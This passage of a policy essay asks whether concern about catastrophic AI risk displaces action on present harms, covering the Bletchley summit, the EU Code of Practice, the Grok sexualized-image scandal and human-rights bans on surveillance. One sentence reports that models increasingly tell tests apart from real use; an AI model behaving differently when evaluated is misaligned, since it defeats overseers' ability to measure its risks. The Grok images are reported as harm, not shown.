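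Swoboda and colleagues set up the argument so that critics must defend four effects at once. This is a weakness, because a critic needs only one effect that is real and large enough to matter. The effect on politicians is probably the best candidate. Since Swoboda and colleagues do not rule distraction out, they disagree with the more careful critics about its size.

A comparison of public attention from late 2023 found that people searched Google for most AI ethics researchers and organizations at least as often after that spring's wave of extinction coverage as before it. Its author worked in AI governance and leaned toward the side worried about catastrophe. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects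 were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is weak because other news may have affected several of these searches at once, and it covers only a few months.

### The Bletchley summit

The best-known institutional case is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's official introduction to the event, says the organizers chose to focus on the misuse of advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control. It says they left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national policy and to international bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe to avoid duplicating work already under way. Three of the four roundtables on risk in the government's program dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, while the fourth covered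 bias, election disruption, crime and global inequality.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reports that Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the AI Now Institute signed it. All four were later missing from the Global Call's list. Large trade union federations also signed the letter. The signatories wrote that people were already being fired by algorithm, unfairly profiled for loans and subjected to biometric surveillance, while the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems.

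Much of the letter was about who had been invited to the summit. The government had limited attendance to around 100 participants, and the signatories objected that the companies building the systems were shaping the rules while the workers and communities most affected had been pushed to the margins. This objection did not depend on the summit's agenda. The signatories also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Amnesty International UK took a harder line in its own statement, urging that commitments made at the summit "must not focus on alarmist narratives."

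Present harms did come up at Bletchley. The chair's statement, published by the UK government, called misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing," but also recorded suggestions that wider societal risks might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The summary of the fourth roundtable, which Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired, went further, describing the societal risks of existing frontier AI as an "existential threat" to democracy.

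In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a parallel set of talks on advanced AI, favored speculative catastrophes and so created a "visibility gap" between the harms people suffer and the risks governments discuss. To help close this gap, they reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural environment. Their review shows that governments had plenty of documented harm to discuss. It does not compare agendas before and after the extinction warnings of 2023, so it cannot show that those warnings displaced other topics.

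### What would prove displacement

The agenda at Bletchley clearly gave priority to catastrophic risks. Whether this displaced attention to present harms depends on what the government would have done otherwise. If nobody had been worried about extinction, Sunak might have held a summit on discrimination, but he might just as easily have held no summit at all.

Internal drafts would be strong evidence of distraction if they showed that officials had planned sessions on bias and dropped them after the extinction statement of May 2023. Staffing records could also help, for instance by showing that the government had moved people from work on discrimination to work on frontier models. The Bletchley organizers said that other institutions were better placed to deal with bias, so a third test is whether those institutions then received enough staff, money and ministers' time to do it. If so, the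 summit was part of a sensible division of labor; otherwise, leaving bias to those institutions amounted to dropping it.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the agenda by comparing it to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to other meetings. The comparison works well for engineered pandemics but less well for hiring software that one company sells in dozens of countries, which is also an international problem.

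Debate over the summits' scope continued after Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers three possible agendas for later summits, two of them broader, but insists that the governance of advanced AI must remain the central focus, while acknowledging that a narrow focus could create artificial divisions within AI governance. It recommends that if governments issue political declarations, they concentrate their political effort on the advanced AI track to maintain momentum. This recommendation makes sense only if political effort at summits is limited, which the critics also assume. So even if the public can worry about several things at once, the diversion claim is more plausible for summits, where a few ministers negotiate one text over two days.

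### What American governments write about

Two studies from 2026 counted the risks in American policy documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covered 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that Congress had not passed. Unfair discrimination came up in 87 of them, and AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes came up in 38.

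Whether present harms get more attention than catastrophic ones depends on what counts as catastrophe. AI with dangerous capabilities came up in 123 documents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 112, both more than discrimination. Some present harms came up far less often. Environmental harm was mentioned in 38 documents, only two of which set out detailed measures against it. The concentration of power was mentioned in 21, with detailed measures in one. The most common subject was the security of AI systems, with 332 documents.

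Hung and colleagues measured how much federal authorities wrote, not how well they protected people. The collection omits general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against hiring discrimination. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the classifying. The biggest limitation for testing the diversion claim is that the totals combine six years, so they cannot show whether discrimination received a smaller share of attention after 2023. The documents have dates, however, and a year-by-year count would be one of the easiest ways to test the claim.

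State AI committees hardly discussed loss of control. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 committees that had published one. They found that 61 percent discussed discrimination and half discussed AI that works worse for some groups than for others. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. Fear of a machine takeover therefore did not keep these committees from doing more about discrimination.

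A better explanation is enthusiasm for AI. The committees gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks, and in agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Industry was also well represented. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. The committees did pay attention to discrimination, but it got little concrete action. Many of their recommendations were vague, such as Alaska's proposal to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI."

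Migineishvili and colleagues describe a similar case in the United States, where the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. Those policies included the order on bias and job displacement that Swoboda and colleagues had cited as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract from present harms. It is easier to argue that innovation policy weakened US action on present harms than that talk of extinction did.

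### Researchers and donors

Researchers who study the two kinds of harm rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and the links between the two fields depended on a small number of authors. The fields can be separate without one displacing the other, since both can grow. But the separation may still help spread the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because people in each field have few colleagues in the other who could tell them what is happening there.

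Critics also suspect that work on catastrophic risks gets too much of the funding. AlgorithmWatch complains that perspectives centered on the far future and on human-level AI "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Such work does have a lot of money behind it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the largest AI safety funder, which gets most of its money from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, listed 184 grants in its AI fund for 2025. Manifund reports that in June 2026 the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience." That program isn't limited to catastrophic risks, since it covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber threats and the safety of AI models.

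Funding for work on present harms has grown as well. The 2023 comparison that Swoboda and colleagues cite also covered grants. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years.

Much larger sums followed. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year program by ten foundations to fund work on democracy, labor, education, the arts and security. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* lists the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, among the first recipients. In Europe, 18 funders pledged €10 million, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners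 pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

These figures can't be properly compared because some are multi-year pledges and others are counts of grants of unknown size. AlgorithmWatch could be right that catastrophe receives more than its share, but that would not mean the money was taken from work on present harms. Tuna and Moskovitz's organization funds about a dozen causes, and if it had not funded AI safety, it might have spent the money on one of those rather than on algorithmic bias.

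## The EU code of practice and whether catastrophe tools reduce present harms

For several months, drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI listed both discrimination and loss of control among the risks that companies would have to assess. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The drafters later removed discrimination from the list but kept loss of control. They published each version, so outsiders can trace how the treatment of present harms and catastrophes changed. The European Commission released the final code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

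A common defense of catastrophe policy is that its tools protect people from present harms as well. The code also allows a test of this defense, because it includes most of those tools, such as testing before release and incident reporting. Half a year after the code came out, one of its signatories was at the center of a scandal over a present harm.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act places extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced models. They must test the models, assess and reduce "systemic risks," report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either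 because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore includes harm to fundamental rights, but only where the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities.

The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a way to meet these duties. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, lists four "specified" risks that every signatory must assess. They are help for attackers with CBRN weapons, help for attackers with large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Critics also object that a focus on CBRN weapons overlooks armies' own uses of AI.

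For each specified risk, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then reassess it. These levels are catastrophe thresholds rather than red lines, because the company writes the criteria itself and may release any model that meets them.

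### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists large-scale discrimination among them. The second draft kept large-scale discrimination as one of five risks that every signatory had to assess, and gave the example of companies using a model to make high-stakes decisions about many people. Privacy violations, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent went on a separate list, which signatories only had to consider. One of the drafters' criteria for the mandatory list was whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess the risk.

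In March 2025 the third draft also moved discrimination to the lower list, which by then was optional. The chairs of the drafting groups wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the AI Act's provisions on scope had guided them. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* infers that the chairs did not count risks to human rights among the main systemic risks because they believed these risks do not mainly stem from high-impact capabilities.

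The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organization, rejected this reading. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), it objected that the drafters required a causal link between frontier capabilities and harm, although the AI Act's preamble gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks it refers to. CDT quotes the drafters' reply that other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms, deal with these risks better.

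Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act were angrier. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's technology chief, they wrote that they had never meant to make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Civil-society groups protested similarly in a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, adding that the draft departed from the first International AI Safety Report, which had included risks to fundamental rights in its scope.

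That last argument is weaker now because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report's second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias and privacy, partly because the UN's scientific panel could cover such broader concerns. But none of the panel's planned briefs is about discrimination, so both the report and the panel could leave it out.

The drafters had a reasonable legal case. An old, weak model can reject women's job applications as easily as a new one can, so it is hard to call discrimination a risk specific to frontier models. But they applied this reasoning unevenly, because they kept manipulation on the list even though people can also run manipulation campaigns with modest models. The drafters could reply that better models manipulate more effectively but do not necessarily discriminate more. However, they had already identified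 in the second draft that advanced models can make discrimination worse, because when many companies build products on one model, its bias can spread to all of them.

The final code is a compromise. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must list possible systemic risks from five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. Companies must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and intimate images. But a company may remove a risk from its list if it judges that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, which it cannot do with the four specified risks. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who work on AI, accepted the result as a first layer of protection but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome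 “first level of protection”*.

The drafts fit the diversion claim more closely than anything in the record of the Bletchley summit. Discrimination was removed from the compulsory list, while catastrophic risks stayed on it. But the drafts do not show that fear of catastrophe caused the removal. The chairs gave a legal reason, and Fortune (2025) placed the lawmakers' letter in the context of industry lobbying and American pressure on the EU. Companies have an interest in a short list, whichever risks are on it. The drafters also came from more than one camp. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the chapter, and Marietje Schaake, who had led the Bletchley roundtable on societal risks, chaired another.

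### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, would edit ordinary internet photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The victims included celebrities, politicians and other women, and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualized images on January 7, when Musk already faced possible legal consequences.

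xAI had signed the code's Safety and Security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. The company had thus accepted the part of the code that deals with the gravest risks, and that part made no visible difference.

One reason is that when users made the images, the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these duties applied from August 2, 2025, but that enforcement could not begin until a year later. The chapter's content was a bigger obstacle, because none of the four specified risks covers sexual images of private individuals. xAI would have had to add such images to its own list of risks and then conclude that they were specific to frontier capabilities, which is doubtful when small apps can also make them. The chapter also applies to models,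 not finished products, and the image generator inside a chatbot may be a separate model that does not count as posing systemic risk.

European authorities turned to other laws. The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under EU data protection law because Grok had used people's photographs to make the images. In France it became a criminal matter, and a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites says prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

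Other laws did cover the harm on paper, so the code's drafters could say that this proves them right. But X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them, as Vergnolle found, and one of the reports classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item." By December 3, 2026, nearly a year after the images spread, the Commission had still not decided the case. It had fined X €120 million under the same law, but for breaking transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn that fine. So although the Digital Services Act was made for present harms, it did little better here than the code's chapter on catastrophes, at least in the first year.

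### The ban on nudification tools

The scandal did produce a new prohibition. The package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act did not mention such images. The EU's member governments and the Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They agreed on a text on May 7, and the ban took effect on December 2, joining the Act's existing prohibitions on practices such as social scoring.

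*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which forbids marketing or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

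The ban is absolute for tools built to undress people. It is more lenient on general-purpose systems, whose makers break the rule only if they sell them without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Those measures include designing prompts safely and detecting abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). An organization that uses such a system is liable only if it uses it to make the forbidden material (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). How much of a red line the ban is for a product like Grok will depend on which safety measures count as reasonable.

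The wording describes what an AI system does, as a behavior-based red line would, but it clearly holds people and companies responsible. This matters because xAI has tried to shift responsibility to a user. In July 2026, it sued a user in South Carolina for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The European ban can apply to both the user and the company.

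Lawmakers took about four months to go from the scandal to an agreed ban, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Europe's attention to catastrophe leaves no room for present harms. It was an easy case, however, since almost nobody defends such images. The same package postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, policing and border control. Parliament's position, set out in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, was to wait until December 2027. For someone unfairly rejected by hiring software, that delay probably matters more than where a voluntary code places discrimination. The Commission justified the package as a boost to competitiveness, so the delay had little to do with fear of extinction.

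### Testing and outside audit

To comply with the new ban, a company will use much the same techniques as for catastrophic risks. It can filter requests, train its model to refuse some of them, and pay testers to try to get around both defenses, whether the aim is to stop the model from undressing a stranger in a photo or from explaining how to make a nerve agent. These techniques work on any harm that shows up in a model's output, but much less well when the harm depends on what an employer or a police force does with that output.

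Before release, a tester could have caught the Grok problem in minutes by uploading a photograph of a clothed adult and asking Grok to remove the clothes. Loss of control is far harder to test for because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Evaluations designed for catastrophic risks may therefore be more reliable at detecting a present harm like this one than at detecting loss of control.

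But xAI probably had enough information. It had advertised a "spicy" mode for Grok's video generator, and Vergnolle concludes that the company had removed safeguards or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. A test helps only if a bad result stops the release. The chapter does require this, but only for risks the company has identified as systemic.

Discrimination is harder to find in advance. Testers can give a model identical résumés under different names and see whether it ranks them differently, and a developer could correct any bias this reveals. But whether real applicants are harmed depends on the instructions and cutoff an employer chooses and on who applies, so someone has to check the employer's decisions after the system is in use. A model developer's tests would also not cover a facial recognition system that a police force bought from a specialized firm.

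Outside audits address a different weakness, which is that companies tend to judge themselves kindly, as X did with its "low risk" rating. The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. After release, companies must also give some outside researchers free access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against these researchers and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

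Researchers who study bias or sexual imagery could make good use of such access. But the access is tied to each systemic risk, so they have a firm claim to it only if the company has listed their subject as one. Even an ideal audit of a model would not include the records of the police force or welfare office that uses it, where an auditor would find out who was wrongly stopped or refused benefits.

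### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Of the tools in the chapter, incident reporting covers present harms most directly. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The wording does not limit this duty to the four specified risks. A report must identify the victims or the affected group, trace the chain of events and, later, analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

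If Grok's model fell under the chapter, xAI arguably owed the Commission's AI Office such a report in January 2026. The chapter does not require companies to publish incident reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI sent one. The first notice would have added little, because the images were already widespread on X. The analysis of causes could have been more useful, because xAI would have had to explain which safeguards were missing and why, in time for regulators to use the information.

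Incident reporting helps people least when they do not know that AI harmed them. A rejected tenant may never learn that software scored the application, and the company that trained the underlying model may not know either. The chapter asks developers to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems, but the business that used the software has little reason to report itself. Reporting also starts after someone has been hurt, although a good report about one victim can protect others.

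Employees often know about a problem before anyone else. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. If a team member had warned a regulator in the autumn, that might have prevented much of what followed.

The chapter gives such a person little protection. It mentions not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. An employee worried about sexual images would be covered only if the company or a court agreed that these posed a systemic risk. The EU's general law on whistleblowers still applies, but the chairs thought existing protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated, anonymous channel. If that channel accepted reports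 about any violation of rights, it would help with present harms at little extra cost. The chapter binds only model developers, so staff at a police force or a bank who see a system going wrong would need separate protection.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document setting out how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The code requires signatories to write a framework, follow it, update it and send it to the AI Office.

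Much of a framework is ordinary good management, which is how it could reduce present harms. The company must name the executives responsible for each part of the work, and a large company is expected to have at least one senior manager who oversees risk without also running the product. The company must give these people enough staff, money and computing power. A regulator who took the resources clause seriously would have questioned whether a safety team of two or three people was enough.

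However, frameworks tend to leave out present harms. The research organization METR, which evaluates AI models, published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for companies to adapt. It draws mainly on the EU chapter, and its imaginary developer wants to address catastrophic risks. Nothing prevents a real company from adding discrimination or intimate images to its list of risks. Because such harms do not fit neatly into levels of capability, the code lets companies use other criteria for risks outside the specified four. But adding a risk gives a company more work and more ways to fail, so few are likely to do it without pressure.

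### Compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number before testing the model. It helps people affected by present harms only indirectly, by bringing some widely used models under the Act's duties to test and report.

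Compute has become a poor guide even to the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training operations leaves out that extra computing. The EU's threshold may also catch too many models. The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

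To fix this, the chairs suggested raising the threshold, adding capability measures and making clear that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. That would make sense for engineered pandemics, but it would also confirm the reading of the law that removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

For present harms, the number of people a system affects is a better trigger than the computing power used to train it. The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its impact, and the criteria include the number of users. Grok, with its tens of millions of users, would be an obvious candidate, but a predictive policing program in one city would not, however much it harmed residents. Neither would a small app that only undresses people in photographs, though the new ban covers such an app regardless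 of computing power.

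## Human rights law as the basis for prohibitions

Human-rights organizations want to ban a use of AI if no safeguard could make it compatible with the rights of the person it is used on. The ban would apply whether the software is a frontier model or a program that a city bought ten years ago. The thresholds in the EU's code, by contrast, are based on the AI model and what it can do.

ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organization that defends free expression, applied this reasoning in a guide for campaigners who want AI red lines. Most of the guide covers facial recognition and other biometric technologies, which identify or classify people by their physical features. Global Partners Digital made a broader proposal in July 2026, just before the UN's meeting in Geneva.

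### The two proposals

Global Partners Digital names four uses on which it sees broad agreement: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate behavior or exploit people's vulnerabilities. It argues that all four undermine people's autonomy and reduce them to objects of control. It reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, and considers ordinary regulation enough where better design or oversight can reduce the harm.

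ARTICLE 19 found campaigners using three arguments for bans: that a technology violates human rights in ways that nobody can mitigate, that it gives institutions too much power over individuals, or that it is inaccurate. ARTICLE 19 warns against relying on inaccuracy alone, because developers can reduce errors, and a facial recognition system that made no mistakes would be even more effective for surveillance. It treats emotion recognition differently because that technology relies on a discredited theory that faces reliably reveal feelings, so better engineering would not make it work.

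According to Global Partners Digital, red lines would create no new obligations. States must already show that any restriction of a right is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and red lines "simply apply that same logic to AI." This argument is useful in negotiations because a government that has ratified the human rights treaties cannot easily claim it never accepted the principle.

If the law already forbids these practices, a red line would mainly add certainty. A police force would know before buying the cameras that it may not use them, whereas without a red line each person under surveillance has to discover it, sue and win. Global Partners Digital is right that the underlying duty is old, but the rule would be new, and governments would still have to negotiate its wording.

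### How a right can lead to a ban

A few human rights are absolute. A government may not torture or enslave anyone, even in wartime, and no benefit to other people can justify doing so. The freedom to hold an opinion is also absolute. Most of the rights that AI surveillance affects, including privacy, freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, are qualified. A government may restrict these only if the restriction passes a test.

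*The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets out how this test applies to AI. The first requirement is legality, meaning that a law must authorize the measure and specify in detail when the authorities may use it. The measure must also have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Governments seldom fail this second requirement, because they can describe almost any policy as serving public safety.

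The harder requirements are necessity and proportionality. A measure is necessary only if it can achieve its aim and no less intrusive measure would work equally well. To judge proportionality, the government has to weigh the importance of the aim against the damage to people's rights. OHCHR adds that the government must count the combined effect of all its surveillance, so a new camera system may be disproportionate in a country that already monitors phones and travel. Whatever the result of this weighing, a restriction must not impair the essence of the right.

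The test usually applies to one measure in one set of circumstances. It leads to a general ban when a practice would fail for the same reason every time it was used. OHCHR's example is a law that makes telephone companies keep records of everybody's communications. Such a law collects data on people who aren't suspected of anything, however carefully officials handle the records. OHCHR reached the same conclusion about social scoring by governments and about AI systems that sort people into groups on discriminatory grounds.

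Of Global Partners Digital's four uses, social scoring and biometric mass surveillance fit this reasoning best, since both cover people regardless of what they have done. Predictive policing is a harder case. OHCHR warned that forecasts can reproduce the bias in old police records, and said that a forecast should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. This limits how police may use forecasts but still allows some uses. Software that names likely offenders also raises more serious objections than software that helps a city decide where to install street lights, so a ban would have to say which it covers.

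A ban on manipulation could have the strongest basis in human rights law, because freedom of thought is absolute and can't be balanced against other interests. However, the law gives little guidance on how to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and Global Partners Digital doesn't define manipulation.

Human rights treaties place these duties on states. As OHCHR explains, a state must not violate rights and must pass laws that protect people from violations by companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously, but they are not a treaty. Global Partners Digital's statement that human rights law binds "both states and companies" therefore goes further than the UN's account.

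### What UN members have accepted

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation rejects mass surveillance and social scoring in a passage on proportionality, so UNESCO's members presented both prohibitions as following from that human rights test. Two years later, the Human Rights Council acknowledged in a resolution on privacy that some new technologies may not be compatible with human rights law. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age* welcomes that wording but argues that future resolutions should ban emotion recognition outright.

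In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote. The resolution called on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. In *Human Rights and AI Governance*, Lampell (2026) cited this resolution and UNESCO's Recommendation in telling the Geneva meeting that calling for red lines was "not a radical proposition." Lampell works for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which supports civil-society groups.

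The record supports this as far as the principle is concerned. But the General Assembly did not name any system or use, so a government can support the resolution and still deny that it applies to its own cameras. The resolution also covers only non-military AI and, like UNESCO's Recommendation, is not binding.

OHCHR has continued to go further than the governments it advises. In a report published on June 18, 2026, it examined what states must do throughout the life of an AI system. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report recommends that states refrain from or prohibit deployment in high-risk areas, including policing, border management, welfare and the military, wherever they cannot effectively mitigate the risks. These areas include the security work that governments most often leave out of their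 rules.

### A protester on the Moscow metro

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the test to facial recognition. On August 23, 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on Telegram. The images did not reveal his name, but police identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 rubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities that he would demonstrate with a "quickly (de)assembled object," the cardboard figure.

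Glukhin said the police had told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the technology. The Court accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had found him so fast, and the Russian government did not deny using the technology. If the Court had required proof, he would have lost because of this secrecy, and the same could happen to most people who suspect that software has identified them.

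The Court accepted that Russian law gave the police some authority for what they did but strongly doubted that the law was precise enough. The rules allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, without limiting whom they could target or why. The government did not identify any procedure for authorizing or supervising the searches.

The judges could perhaps have stopped there, but they went on to assume that the police had the legitimate aim of preventing crime and asked whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and held that its live use, in which cameras identify people as they pass, requires the highest level of justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which deserve extra protection. His offense was minor, and he had acted alone and peacefully,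 without blocking traffic, damaging property or endangering anyone. The Court unanimously found that Russia had violated his right to private life, because using the technology against him met no "pressing social need." It also found that his conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

The Court ruled for Glukhin, but it said it was deciding only whether police use of facial recognition was justified against him, not whether it is justified in general. Cocito's (2024) commentary on the case, *Glukhin v. Russia*, concludes that the judges considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. ARTICLE 19 had intervened in the case and called biometric mass surveillance one of the greatest threats to fundamental rights in the digital age, but the Court did not adopt a rule against it.

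The outcome depends heavily on the facts. Suppose police use live facial recognition at a large march to find someone they suspect of planning a shooting there. That aim is far weightier than punishing a missing notification, but the cameras have to scan every marcher, and the police could learn who attended. In a 2020 report that the Court quoted, the UN human rights commissioner noted doubts about whether facial recognition at peaceful protests could ever pass the test. The commissioner discouraged the technology but stopped short of an absolute rule, accepting that police might record a protest if they had concrete signs of serious crime, such as the use of firearms.

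### The same cameras under a catastrophe threshold

Catastrophe thresholds vary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model behaves in certain dangerous ways. The law imposes safety duties related to such risks and does not ban anything, but a legislature could use the same numbers for a red line.

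Moscow's facial recognition system would fall far below a threshold based on deaths or financial losses. Glukhin lost €283 and nobody was injured. Adding up the losses of everyone the police identified at protests would not reach the threshold either, because those losses did not come from a single incident and were mostly not financial. Moscow went from about 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in 2017 to more than 220,000 in 2022 without bringing the system any closer to the threshold. A capability threshold would not cover the system either, because recognizing faces does not help anyone build a weapon or involve software escaping human control. The main damage is what the Court called a "chilling effect", in which people stay at home because they fear that the police will identify them, and counting deaths or financial losses does not measure this.

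The results are reversed when a company has just trained a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A threshold based on that ability could stop the release before anyone fell ill. The privacy test cannot be applied at that stage, because no government has interfered with anyone's private life and no victim exists who could bring a case. If the government then prohibited the model, a court could apply the test to the prohibition and ask whether it restricted the company's rights more than necessary. The court would probably uphold the ban, but the test would only limit what the government may do, not require it to act.

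A trigger based on the number of people affected might cover a city with 220,000 cameras, but it would not cover a village police force that used a single camera to identify everyone who attended a minority's place of worship. That use would be very hard to justify under human rights law.

### Balancing interests and drawing lines

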